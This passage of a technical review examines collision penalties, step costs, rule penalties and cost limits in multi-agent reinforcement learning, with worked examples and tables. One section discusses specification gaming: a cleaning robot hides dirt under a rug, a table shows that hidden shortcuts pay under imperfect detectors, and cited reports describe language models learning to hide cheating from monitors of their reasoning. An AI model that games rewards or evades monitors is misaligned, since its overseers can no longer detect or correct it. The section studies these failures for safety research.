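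Changing the training opponents had large effects even when the reward stayed the same. The team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October agent. Each race has 39 points available, so 19.5 is a tie.

| Opponents during training | Team score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers only | Middling | Many |
| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Uncompetitive | Agents avoided rivals |
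| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best of the three | Fewest questionable ones |

The built-in drivers are slow and behave much alike, so agents trained only against them never learned to handle other kinds of opponent. Agents trained against aggressive rivals learned that being near another car usually ends in a collision, so they kept away. Like the first timid agents, they were penalised for crashes they could do little to prevent.

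Training the agent only against copies of itself did not work either. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only its own copies doesn't expect this, so it runs into the back of the human's car and gets the blame. Wurman and colleagues point out that in chess or Go, a player is never penalised for an opponent's weak move.

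The right weight for a collision penalty depends on the agent's opponents. If those opponents change, the same weight can make the agent too aggressive or too timid.

### A penalty that needs no contact

Agents can also get in each other's way without touching, and in some settings contact is too late a signal. Robots that fall over may break. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall to play one-against-one football, first in simulation and then on a real pitch of 5 by 4 metres. One part of the reward discouraged a player from interfering with its opponent:

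$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} -\cos\theta & \text{if the opponent is within 1 metre} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the player's velocity and the "heading of the opponent", which probably means the direction from the player to the opponent. A player would then lose 1 per step for moving straight at a nearby opponent, 0.5 for moving at 60 degrees to that line, and nothing for moving past at a right angle. If the phrase instead meant the direction the opponent faces, running head-on into the opponent would give $\cos\theta = -1$ and earn a bonus, which would defeat the purpose of the penalty.

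The interference term has a weight of 1, while scoring a goal earns a reward of 1,000 and conceding one carries a penalty of 1,000. Because the interference penalty applies 40 times a second and a goal counts only once, pressing straight at an opponent for 25 seconds, half the length of an episode, cancels out the reward for a goal before discounting. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for pressing forever is 100, equal to the present value of a goal about 5.7 seconds away. A player therefore loses little by challenging for the ball when a goal is near, and has good reason not to crowd its opponent otherwise.

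The penalty covers a lot of harmless behaviour. A player that walks towards an opponent to take the ball fairly receives the same penalty as one that intends to knock the opponent over, even if it stops in time. The formula also misses several kinds of interference. It doesn't penalise a player for standing still in its opponent's path, because that player isn't moving towards anyone, or for swinging an arm or leg while its body isn't approaching.

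The penalty per step also doesn't depend on speed. Covering half a metre towards the opponent at 0.5 metres per second takes 40 steps and incurs a penalty of 40, but at half that speed the penalty is 80. A charge is therefore penalised less than a careful approach, the reverse of GT Sophy's rear-end penalty. If the program applies the cosine exactly as written, moving away also earns a bonus, so a player could rush in for −40, back off slowly for +80 and repeat. Potential-based shaping would rule out such loops. Haarnoja and colleagues report no such behaviour, and a player that keeps rushing in and out also gives up chances to score.

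How much the penalty reduced fouling is unknown, because the researchers tested the reward by removing two of the terms for speed but never the interference term. In ten trials with a motionless opponent between the player and the ball, the player walked round the opponent every time and scored nine goals, but it might have done so without the penalty, since that is also the sensible way to reach the ball. The network's value estimates were low for positions close to an opponent who was far from the ball, which the researchers attribute to the penalty. When the opponent was near the ball, the estimates were highest along the line where the player could block a shot, so the players had learned to obstruct when it helped them defend.

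### Racing agents since GT Sophy

Unlike GT Sophy, the racer built by Lee and colleagues has no exact knowledge of other cars. When driving, it uses only a small camera image and data from its own sensors. In races on three tracks, it started last behind 19 built-in drivers. It beat a human champion on all three, and on the narrow Tokyo track it also beat a version of GT Sophy. At Sarthe, however, it spent more time in contact with other cars than either the champion or GT Sophy did. Most of the collisions happened at the first corner. The researchers suggest that GT Sophy avoided them because it perceived more precisely, which fits the earlier finding that an agent needs good information to make use of a collision penalty.

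Two features of the experiment make it hard to judge how well the racer avoids contact. From each training run, its designers considered only policies that spent less time in contact than the champion had in his worst race, and chose the one with the largest winning margin. Selection therefore partly explains the low contact time here too. The racer also faced only built-in drivers in both training and testing, and GT Sophy's designers had found that agents trained this way often collide with other opponents.

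Other researchers have tried to automate reward design. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a now superseded language model, to write the reward functions. The prompt gave it a one-sentence goal of winning races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, along with a commented list of the variables that describe the game's state and the agent's actions. The model wrote ten reward functions as code. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements of which agents had driven better, and the system trained an agent on each. A second model then compared the agents' driving and picked a winner, and a person commented on it. The whole process ran for four rounds.

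A final agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars, and no more time off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents, out of 10 | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reward functions per round, with human comments | 10 | 3 |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Ten per round, with a model's comments instead | 3 | 1 |

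Human comments apparently mattered more than the number of candidates. The filter probably contributed little, because it predicted which reward functions would lead to good driving only after about 100 comparisons, and each run produced ten per round. The weights were also hard to set. When the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward function until its scores almost perfectly matched those of a good one, the retrained agent finished higher in one case but also collided more. Two reward functions can give very similar scores to recorded driving and still lead to different behaviour in training, where the agent explores situations that the recordings do not contain.

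Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, kept the form of the reward and learned two of its weights, those for overtaking and for collisions. They collected 79 drives at Sarthe and made 118 comparisons, once preferring the more aggressive drive of each pair and once the more timid one. Their method, Soft-TAC, looks for weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\right]$$

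where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two drives, $y$ is 1 if the first is preferred and −1 if the second is, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score reacts to a difference. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so a comparison that the reward gets badly wrong has little further pull on the weights. Under cross-entropy, the usual method, such a comparison keeps pulling hard and can cancel out the others. The two methods arrived at these weights:

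| Reward | Overtaking | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | Near 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

Agents trained on these rewards started last against 19 built-in drivers, in each of the game's 552 cars. Compared with the default, the aggressive Soft-TAC agents collided more and left the track more often, but they did not attempt significantly more passes or finish significantly higher. Heavy contact can spin a car round, and running wide slows it down. The timid Soft-TAC agents collided less, attempted fewer passes and finished lower than the default. Their lower finishes may be due as much to the lack of any reward for overtaking as to the larger collision penalty. The experiment shows that a designer can make agents bolder or more timid by changing the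 overtaking reward and the collision penalty together, but it doesn't show what each does alone.

### Does an agent need both kinds of penalty?

GT Sophy's history suggests a general recipe: a weak penalty for all contact, plus strong ones for clear misconduct. A small example shows when the recipe is necessary. Suppose an agent comes up behind a rival and has four options. Dropping back earns 0. Racing cleanly earns 3, but a skilled driver still touches the rival by accident one time in ten. A sly bump that the blame rule overlooks earns 8, and openly ramming the rival earns 40. The agent's expected rewards are then:

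| Penalties | Drop back | Race cleanly | Sly bump | Open ramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 8 | **40** |
| 10 for any contact | 0 | 2 | −2 | **30** |
| 45 for any contact | **0** | −1.5 | −37 | −5 |
| 40 for blamed hits only | 0 | 3 | **8** | 0 |
| 10 for any contact, 30 more for blamed hits | 0 | **2** | −2 | 0 |

Clean racing is the best choice only in the last row. The third row corresponds to the car that pulled over and the fourth to the agents that found loopholes.

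Skill matters as much as the penalties. If the driver touches its rival by accident half the time, clean racing in the last row earns 3 − 5 = −2, so the driver drops back instead. No contact penalty can make clean racing the best choice for this driver, because the penalty would have to be below 6 to beat dropping back and above 10 to beat the sly bump.

As with the fines in the apple game, the right combination of penalties also depends on the reward for misconduct. If open ramming earned 20 instead of 40, a single penalty of 20 for any contact would be enough, because clean racing would earn 1, ramming 0 and the sly bump −12. The narrow penalties are needed only when the reward for the worst behaviour is so high that a general penalty large enough to stop it would also deter careful agents.

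The published experiments support the general penalty for all contact better than the narrow penalties. Removing the general penalty made GT Sophy too aggressive, so the narrow penalties were not enough on their own. Nobody ran the opposite test on the October agent, keeping the general penalty and removing only the narrow ones. The evidence for the narrow penalties is that a larger general penalty made the agent timid at Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, where hitting a rival is hardest to avoid. On the other two tracks, the designers managed without the unsporting-collision penalty but kept the one for rear-end hits.

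Designers have still used the combination. The GT Sophy reward that Ma and colleagues used for comparison in their racing study has a constant penalty for any collision and another, based on the squared speed difference, that applies only when a rule finds the agent at fault. Of the 200 reward functions the language model wrote, 59% added a reward for overtaking without a collision. In the example, the driver would be rewarded for a pass only if the cars never touch, which removes the gain from a sly bump without having to decide who is to blame. A driver whose rival swerves into it would also lose the reward, but it would be no worse off than if it had stayed behind.

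## Costs on steps, places and broken rules

GT Sophy's collision penalties applied when two cars touched, but agents can also interfere with each other's work without touching or even perceiving each other. A designer can make steps cost more in some places than in others, or penalise agents that break a written rule. Such costs are easy to define, but the designer has to know beforehand where problems will arise and needs a reliable way to count them.

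### Two grids that produce a tie

Altmann and colleagues, who define emergence in terms of policies that succeed alone but fail together, built two small grids in which this happens. An agent loses 1 point of reward for each step and gains 50 for each target. They prepared each agent separately before putting the two together, as might happen in a factory that buys robots from different suppliers. Some agents were planners, which used a complete map to find a short route without accounting for the other agent. Others were learners, which observed only their own position and that of the nearest target.

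In one grid, coins lie along a quarter circle. The left agent starts equally far from the upper-left and lower-right coins, so it picks one at random. If it heads for the lower-right coin, the other agent, which starts closer to that coin, gets there first, and the same happens at every later coin. In a layout with five coins, one agent collected all five in 20 steps while the other trailed behind and got none.

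The other grid has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent's target is in the opposite room. The agents start at the same distance from the doorway, arrive together and block each other. Neither reaches its target before the run ends at the 30-step limit.

### Making some steps cheaper than others

For the planners, Altmann and colleagues broke these ties by making the cost of a step depend on where the agent takes it. In the coin grid, the new cost is

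$$c(y) = 0.55 + 0.05\,y$$

where $y$ is the agent's row. The change pushes the left agent upwards, so $y$ must count rows from the top. Suppose the agent stands in row 9, with one coin eight steps straight up and another eight steps to the right. Under the old costs, either trip cost 8. Now a step along row 9 still costs 1, but the steps through rows 8 to 1 cost only 6.2 in total, so the agent goes up and leaves the right-hand coins to its partner. Potential-based shaping could not have broken this tie for a planner that compares complete routes, because it adds the same total to each.

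The new costs break ties, but they can also make an agent choose a longer trip. If the coin on the right were only seven steps away, the trip would cost 7, and the agent would still choose the longer trip upwards. Both agents face the same costs, and the change helps because they start in different places. If the same two coins were tied for both agents, both would go up.

The doorway needed a more elaborate formula:

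$$c(x, y) = 1 - \frac{5}{y}\,\sqrt[3]{\frac{x}{4} - 1}$$

In row 5, a step costs 1.63 at $x = 3$, 1 at $x = 4$ and 0.37 at $x = 5$. With these costs, the agent in the right-hand room takes a longer route around the middle of its room and reaches the doorway later, after the other agent has come through.

As printed, the formula makes the cost negative in some positions. At $x = 5$ and $y = 1$, a step has a cost of about −2.15, so the agent is rewarded for taking it. A planner that makes a single tour of the grid has little chance to exploit this, but a learner with the same costs might move back and forth there instead of heading for its target.

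### What repaired the learners

The cost changes applied only to the planners. Altmann and colleagues corrected the learners' behaviour by changing what the learners observe and adding a detour target.

In the coin grid, each learner's observation includes only the coin that a distance formula picks out as nearest. A learner that sees the wrong coin will probably chase it even if the step costs change. The researchers therefore changed the formula so that if another agent stands on the path to a coin, the coin's distance increases by the number of steps to that agent. In the five-coin layout, this added 4 to the distance of the lower-right coin, so the left learner saw the upper-left coin instead and collected two coins while its partner collected three. The change can take effect too late when two paths cross just before the coin.

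In the doorway grid, if a learner and the other agent are equally far from their targets, the learner must first visit an extra tile in the corner. The left agent goes there, turns round and reaches the doorway after its partner has passed. The agents had to practise reaching this tile in training.

Both remedies worked in these tests. Both kinds of agent showed the trailing fault in 15 of 20 generated layouts, which had between 2 and 12 coins. The remedies reduced the steps needed to collect all the coins by at least four on average. At the doorway, where the agents had been deadlocked for 30 steps, the learners now succeeded in 13 steps and the planners in 16.8. The learners' detour added two steps, which implies a direct route of about 11. The planners' costs therefore added nearly six steps to avoid a collision that a shorter wait would have prevented.

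These averages make training look more reliable than it was. In the doorway task, training converged for only 6 of 10 random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting weights and its random choices). In the coin task, the researchers left out one of ten seeds because training did not converge. Nobody tried the position-dependent costs on the learners, so it is unknown whether those costs would have worked for them.

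For the planners, the designer must also find out where the agents get in each other's way before choosing the costs. The doorway formula suits one floor plan and one pair of starting points. If a robot started two cells further back, it would arrive at a different time, and the same costs might cause a deadlock instead of preventing one.

### Factory rules as penalties

A designer who cannot predict where agents will meet can instead penalise them for breaking rules anywhere. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Each agent carries an item that needs four processing steps, and may have to choose between several suitable machines. Most cells hold only one agent at a time, so agents compete for machines and for the paths between them.

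"Specification-aware training", as the researchers call it, turns every requirement into a term in a running score:

$$\Phi = n_{\text{tasks}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{steps}} - 0.2\,n_{\text{machines}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{paths}} - 0.4\,n_{\text{collisions}} - n_{\text{emergency}}$$

The score's terms count finished tasks, elapsed steps, uses of a machine, attempts to leave the marked paths, collisions, and failures to freeze while an emergency signal is on. At each step, an agent's reward is the change in this score. An agent that finishes its four tasks in 30 steps, uses machines six times, leaves the paths three times and collides twice receives 4 − 3 − 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −1.3 in total. An agent that stands still for the full 50 steps receives −5, so working still yields a higher reward.

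The score is a potential, but its terms are in effect ordinary penalties, because the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria does not help here. The guarantee preserves the best behaviour under some original reward, and this factory has no reward apart from the score. In most of the experiments, the learners also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step while the shaping used no discount, which breaks the theorem's conditions.

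In their last experiment, Ritz and colleagues restored the conditions by removing the discount and moving agents to an end state with a potential of zero. Taken literally, this would make the rewards in every episode add up to zero whatever the agents did, because the final step would subtract the whole score. The agents learned anyway, so the final reward apparently had little influence on them.

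Agents gain nothing by breaking most of these rules. Using the wrong machine leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that tries to enter a full cell stays where it is. The penalties mainly help agents learn sooner what they would eventually have learned from wasted steps. Only the emergency rule conflicts with the task, because an agent can finish earlier by ignoring the signal.

### Compliance and speed in the factory

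With four agents that each learned from their own reward, small penalties were enough to minimise wrong machine use and departures from the paths, but collisions took a larger one. The path penalty did not slow the work, and the collision penalty slowed learning only when it was large. The machine penalty made agents take longer to finish, and more so as its weight rose. This may be because the formula counts every use of a machine, including the necessary ones, so a weight of 0.2 reduces the reward for a finished task from 1 to 0.8.

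The researchers then compared three rewards. One contained only the task reward and the step cost. Another applied all the relevant penalties from the start. The third phased them in, starting with the path penalty alone and adding the others later in training.

| Setting | Penalties | Rule-breaking | Steps needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | All from the start | Notably less than with no penalties | About the same as with no penalties |
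| 8 agents | All from the start | Less than with no penalties | More than with no penalties |
| 8 agents | Phased in | Nearly as little as with all from the start | Fewer than with all from the start |
| 6 agents, emergency signal | All from the start | No emergency violations, few others | Not finished within 50 |
| 6 agents, emergency signal | Phased in | Little of any kind | Finished at an adequate speed |

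Ignoring the emergency signal for one step saves about 0.1 in step costs but incurs a penalty of 1, so obeying is clearly better, and the agents did obey. A badly chosen weight therefore does not explain the emergency result. Learners start by acting at random, and if most of what they try during an emergency brings a large penalty, they may learn to avoid acting before they discover that finishing tasks earns reward. Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties are unsuitable at the start of training because they discourage exploration.

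How well phasing worked depended on the learning method. With phased penalties, eight agents trained on individual rewards finished almost as fast as agents without the extra penalties. VDN and QMIX instead train agents on a shared team reward and estimate each agent's contribution. Shared rewards, as in Cleanup, make it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions mattered. With VDN, phasing disrupted learning, and the agents were only slightly faster than with all penalties from the start. With QMIX, agents with phased penalties were slower than those without the extra penalties but faster than those with all penalties from the start. QMIX agents broke more rules than the others whether the penalties were absent, phased in or present from the start.

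With phasing, the researchers also raised the rate of random exploration back to 25% and reset part of the learning algorithm whenever the penalties changed. They do not report a run with these resets and constant penalties, so some of the gain may come from the extra exploration.

Forbidding certain moves would have been an alternative. Ritz and colleagues point out that blocking collisions keeps agents from hitting each other at a shared exit but doesn't teach any of them to wait, so they can still deadlock.

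### Dirt under the rug

The factory program detected every broken rule. In practice, a penalty depends on a detector, and training reduces whatever the detector registers. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example with one cleaning robot, which has 40 steps to clear four dirty cells on a 5 × 5 grid. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so it cannot distinguish a clean cell from a covered one.

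A robot trained on the sensor's readings reached a score of 23 out of 24, covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then added a cost of 1 for every covered cell and another 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end. The training reward became

$$r = \Delta(\text{sensor score}) + F - 2 \times \text{cost}$$

where $F$ is a potential-based term that guides the robot towards dirt and the bin. (Osei calls the weight of 2 a Lagrange multiplier, but it never changes, so it is a fixed penalty.) Covering a cell now earns 1 − 2 = −1, while picking up dirt and delivering it still earns 1.

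| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |

The sensor readings are identical, so anyone watching only the sensor would have missed both the fault and the repair. The penalty worked because the program tracked, separately and without error, what the robot did with the dirt. In this grid, the gain in the sensor score always equals the units delivered plus the cost, because each cleared cell ends up covered, delivered or still held by the robot. If the episode ended as soon as the cost reached 1, deliveries could fall short of the sensor's gain by at most one unit. Osei proved this bound but did not train a robot under such a rule.

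The repaired robot still incurred a cost of 1 because it ended the run holding a unit of dirt. Osei attributes its incomplete cleaning to inefficient navigation, but discounting may also have contributed. The penalty for undelivered dirt is applied only at the last step, and the robot discounts future rewards and penalties by a factor of 0.95 per step. If it picks up dirt 14 or more steps before the end, the discounted penalty is smaller than the immediate gain of 1. The robot's observations also contain no clock, so it cannot predict when the penalty is due.

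It is unclear how much of the repair came from the penalty, because the penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the level without the penalty. The experiment also used only one layout.

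### When hiding is cheaper than stopping

The robot could not hide from Osei's cost counter. Suppose instead that an agent can choose between honest work worth 3, an open shortcut worth 5 and a hidden shortcut worth 4.5, because hiding takes some effort. The detector catches 90% of open shortcuts and 10% of hidden ones. The agent's expected rewards are:

| Fine | Honest work | Open shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
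|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | **5** | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | **4.2** |
| 10 | 3 | −4 | **3.5** |
| 16 | **3** | −9.4 | 2.9 |

With a fine of 3, the agent still takes a shortcut every time, even though detections fall from 90% of attempts to 10%. Only a fine above 15 makes honest work its best choice. If the detector also wrongly flags honest agents one time in ten, no fine is large enough to do this.

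Baum makes a similar argument in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) about AI agents that receive a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Baum adds that more training can make such an agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Choosing the penalty's weight is hard for the same reason. In experiments described in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), light and infrequent penalties failed to stop models from cheating on their tasks, while heavier ones suppressed the cheating but risked teaching models mainly to evade detection.

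Google saw this kind of shift in a small training run that put direct pressure on a language model's written reasoning, according to its Gemini 4 Argon safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheats that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

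The cleaning robot and Google's model were both single agents. In a group, a detector often has to determine both whether harm occurred and which agent caused it, which can create loopholes like those in GT Sophy's blame rules.

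## Cost limits enforced during training

All the penalties described so far require the designer to choose a weight, and the right weight depends on things designers seldom know, such as how much an agent gains by misbehaving. With a cost limit, the designer instead chooses an acceptable level of harm, and the training algorithm searches for a weight that keeps harm at that level. Choosing a limit is often easier, but the limit applies only to average harm, and agents can exceed it for long stretches of training.

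### Stating the limit

Researchers call a Markov game with cost limits a constrained Markov game. For a team with a shared reward, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the joint policy, $r_t$ the team's reward at step $t$, $c_t$ its cost, $T$ the length of an episode and $d$ the cost limit. If agents have separate rewards, each maximises its own and may have its own limit. Whether an agent meets its limit can then depend on the others, because even a careful robot collides with reckless ones. (A later section covers who should pay for such shared costs.)

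This version does not discount costs, but others do. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), an early work on teams with cost limits, defines the limit on discounted costs. Because later costs count for less, agents can cause much more harm late in an episode without exceeding the limit.

### Four updates of a multiplier

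The usual method repeats three steps:

1. Train the agents on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier.
2. Run the resulting policy and measure its average cost per episode, $C$.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d))$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The multiplier never drops below zero, because a negative one would reward harm.

Suppose warehouse robots have 60 chances per episode to save time by pushing past each other, and each push causes a collision. The time saved is worth between 0 and 6 points of reward, spread evenly over the 60 chances. After training, the robots push only when the saving is worth more than $\lambda$, so they collide $60 - 10\lambda$ times. With a limit of 20 collisions and a step size of 0.15, the first four updates are:

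| Update | Multiplier during training | Collisions | Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.15 × 40 = +6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.15 × (−20) = −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 0.15 × 10 = +1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 15 | 0.15 × (−5) = −0.75 | 3.75 |

The first update overshoots, raising the multiplier to 6, and the robots never push, even when pushing would save a lot of time. The swings then shrink, and the multiplier settles at 4, where the robots collide 20 times.

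A step size of 0.05 avoids the overshoot, but the multiplier rises slowly towards 4, and the robots exceed the limit while it rises. With a step size of 0.25, the multiplier never settles. Starting at 0, it moves to 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25 and 1.25 in its first five updates.

Real training programs update the multiplier before the policy has fully adapted to the previous change. Diddigi and colleagues therefore change the multiplier more slowly than the policy. Otherwise, they would be measuring the cost of agents that had not yet responded to the last change.

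### How a limit differs from a fixed penalty

A designer who knew how much time the robots save could fix the penalty at 4, but that penalty would be too low if orders became more urgent. If a push then saved up to 12 points, collisions would rise from 20 to 40 under the fixed penalty. A multiplier would rise to 8 and bring collisions back to 20.

If the savings instead fall by half, the fixed penalty stops every collision. Under the cost limit, the multiplier falls to 2 and the robots still collide 20 times, although each push now gains them at most 3 points. The collisions continue because a limit gives agents no reason to cause less harm than it allows.

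Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRAX*, a set of safety tests for single robots, that reward shaping leaves the designer to balance performance against safety, while an explicit constraint lets the agent find the balance itself. The designer still has to decide what counts as harm and how much to accept.

Searching for a fixed penalty can take a lot of work, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) found in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. They mainly studied shields, programs that block any action that could lead to an unsafe state, but also trained agents with penalties for comparison. In one task, nine simulated cars each follow the car ahead as closely as they can without crashing. In the other, ten units of a chemical plant manage their stocks without letting a tank overflow.

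For each task, the researchers started with a penalty of 100 for every step in an unsafe state and doubled it repeatedly until the agents became less safe. They arrived at 1,600 for the cars and 25,600 for the plant. The plant's best penalised policy had a total cost of 291 per episode, so the penalty for one unsafe step was nearly 90 times that total.

The cars still committed many safety violations after the search. The best penalised policy outperformed the shielded one at the task because its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Its following distances, summed over all cars and a 100-second episode, came to 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the shielded policy. In the plant, the shielded agents had the lower cost, 172, but they also used a different learning algorithm.

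A multiplier method also searches for a weight, but within one training run, and it can lower the weight as well as raise it. It has a stated target, whereas the doubling search could only look for the weight that gave the highest safety.

### The limit applies to the average

The update rule bounds the average cost over all the updates. Each new multiplier is at least $\lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)$, because taking the maximum with zero can only raise it. Adding up $K$ updates and rearranging gives

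$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} C_k - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) prove a version of this for their method in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. In the warehouse, the four measured costs average 26.25, which is 6.25 above the limit and equal to the bound, 3.75/(0.15 × 4) = 6.25. If the multiplier is still near 4 after 100 updates, the average excess is at most about 0.27.

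This works only if the multiplier levels off. If the agents cannot find a way to cause less harm, the multiplier keeps rising and the bound never becomes tight. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case where the program's cost estimates leave out an unsafe action, so the multiplier grows forever and the policy stays unsafe. When agents choose their actions separately, even the best multiplier can fail to produce the best policy within the limit, as the next section explains.

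Agents can also meet a limit on average cost while exceeding it in single episodes. Robots that alternate between 0 and 40 collisions meet an average limit of 20. Diddigi and colleagues give an example in which two agents walk to the same target on a 4 × 4 grid. Sharing a cell has a cost of 1, and the strictest limit is an average of 0.1 per episode. The agents learned separate routes of equal length from one corner, but from another the only shortest route runs straight up the edge, so both took it and overlapped every time. That start comes up in only one episode in 16, so it adds 0.06 to the average.

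The bound also does not prevent collisions during training. The warehouse robots collide 60 times in their first measured episode. These collisions do no damage in a simulation, but a company that trained real robots this way would have to pay for repairs.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

Researchers often compare new methods with two algorithms that Gu and colleagues described in a 2023 article on multi-robot control. One of them, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds a multiplier $\lambda$ to MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training multiple agents. MAPPO changes the policy in small steps by giving no further credit once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, raising a good action's probability from 10% to 12% earns credit, but raising it to 15% earns no more. MAPPO-Lagrangian takes the same small steps to increase reward minus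 $\lambda$ times cost.

At each update, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) considers only policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit. It searches these for the highest estimated reward. This is meant to prevent costs from exceeding the limit, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian responds only after it has measured an excess.

In tests by Shmueli and Shperberg, MACPO exceeded two of three tight cost limits after 10 million training steps, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three. MACPO's estimates can be wrong, so a policy update that looks safe may still exceed the limit.

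### Training in a learned simulator

Both algorithms need new experience from the environment for every update. Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, needs less because it learns a simulator. A neural network learns from the agents' real episodes to predict what happens next, including the reward and each agent's cost. The agents then practise in 14-step stretches that the network generates.

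The multiplier, however, uses the cost of the real episodes. This matters because the simulator underestimated real costs in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in two of the set-ups. If the warehouse robots' multiplier relied on such a simulator, a simulated cost of 20 would correspond to about 30 real collisions.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested the method on simulated robots that earn reward for running but incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost limit of 5 allows speeding 0.5% of the time. Each agent controls part of one robot's body. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, two agents control three joints each. On Ant, a four-legged robot, either two agents control four joints each or four agents control two each. The table shows average reward and cost, with results within the cost limit in bold.

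| Task and limit | CA-MAMBA, default step size, 1 million steps | CA-MAMBA, tenfold step size, 1 million steps | MACPO, 10 million steps | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents, 0.2 | 2268 at 24.3 | 1618 at 4.1 | 859 at 1.2 | **1549 at 0.1** |
| Ant, four agents, 1 | 1241 at 2.5 | 1559 at 4.2 | 1098 at 3.4 | **1723 at 0.4** |
| HalfCheetah, two agents, 5 | 1973 at 18.2 | **1481 at 4.6** | **1317 at 5.0** | **1138 at 0.1** |

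On HalfCheetah, CA-MAMBA got more reward than either comparison method with a tenth of the experience, but only with the larger step size. Its average cost of 4.6 comes from three runs, and their spread implies that at least one ended above 5. The average was also over the limit at 800,000 and 900,000 steps, so stopping at either point would have counted as a failure. On Ant, CA-MAMBA exceeded both cost limits with either step size.

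MAPPO-Lagrangian's low reward on HalfCheetah probably has little to do with the cost limit. When Shmueli and Shperberg raised the limit to 25, the algorithm earned almost the same reward, 1141, and still incurred no cost. It had apparently not learned to run fast enough for the limit to matter. The comparison therefore shows mainly that CA-MAMBA learns from less experience.

It does not necessarily save computing time. A million HalfCheetah steps took about 4.5 hours with CA-MAMBA, 1.1 with MACPO and 0.7 with MAPPO-Lagrangian. At those rates, the rivals' 10 million steps would take about 11 and 7 hours. The method makes most sense where experience is expensive, as with real machines, but there its breaches during training would matter most. On the two-agent Ant with a limit of 25, the average cost developed as follows:

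| Training steps | 100,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 7 | 53 | 83 | 33 | 17 |

The robot stayed within the cost limit while it was slow, exceeded the limit as it learned to run, and slowed down again once the multiplier had grown. Over the million steps, its total cost above the limit was higher than MACPO's.

Speeding harms no other agent, so these tasks test control of a shared cost, not interference between agents. Battles in the game StarCraft come closer to testing interference, because each agent controls one soldier. In one test, the cost counted pairs of moving allies that came too close to each other, with a limit of zero. On nine of ten maps, CA-MAMBA won more battles after 100,000 steps than MACPO did after 1 million. But CA-MAMBA had a lower cost on only four maps, with one tie. MACPO won no battles on seven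 of the maps, so neither algorithm was good at both winning and keeping allies apart.

### Where the multiplier starts

CA-MAMBA's multiplier starts close to zero and changes slowly, which explains many of the missed limits. Shmueli and Shperberg also tried fixed weights on HalfCheetah. Their program rescales its estimates of reward and cost to the same spread, so a weight of 1 makes the two equally important.

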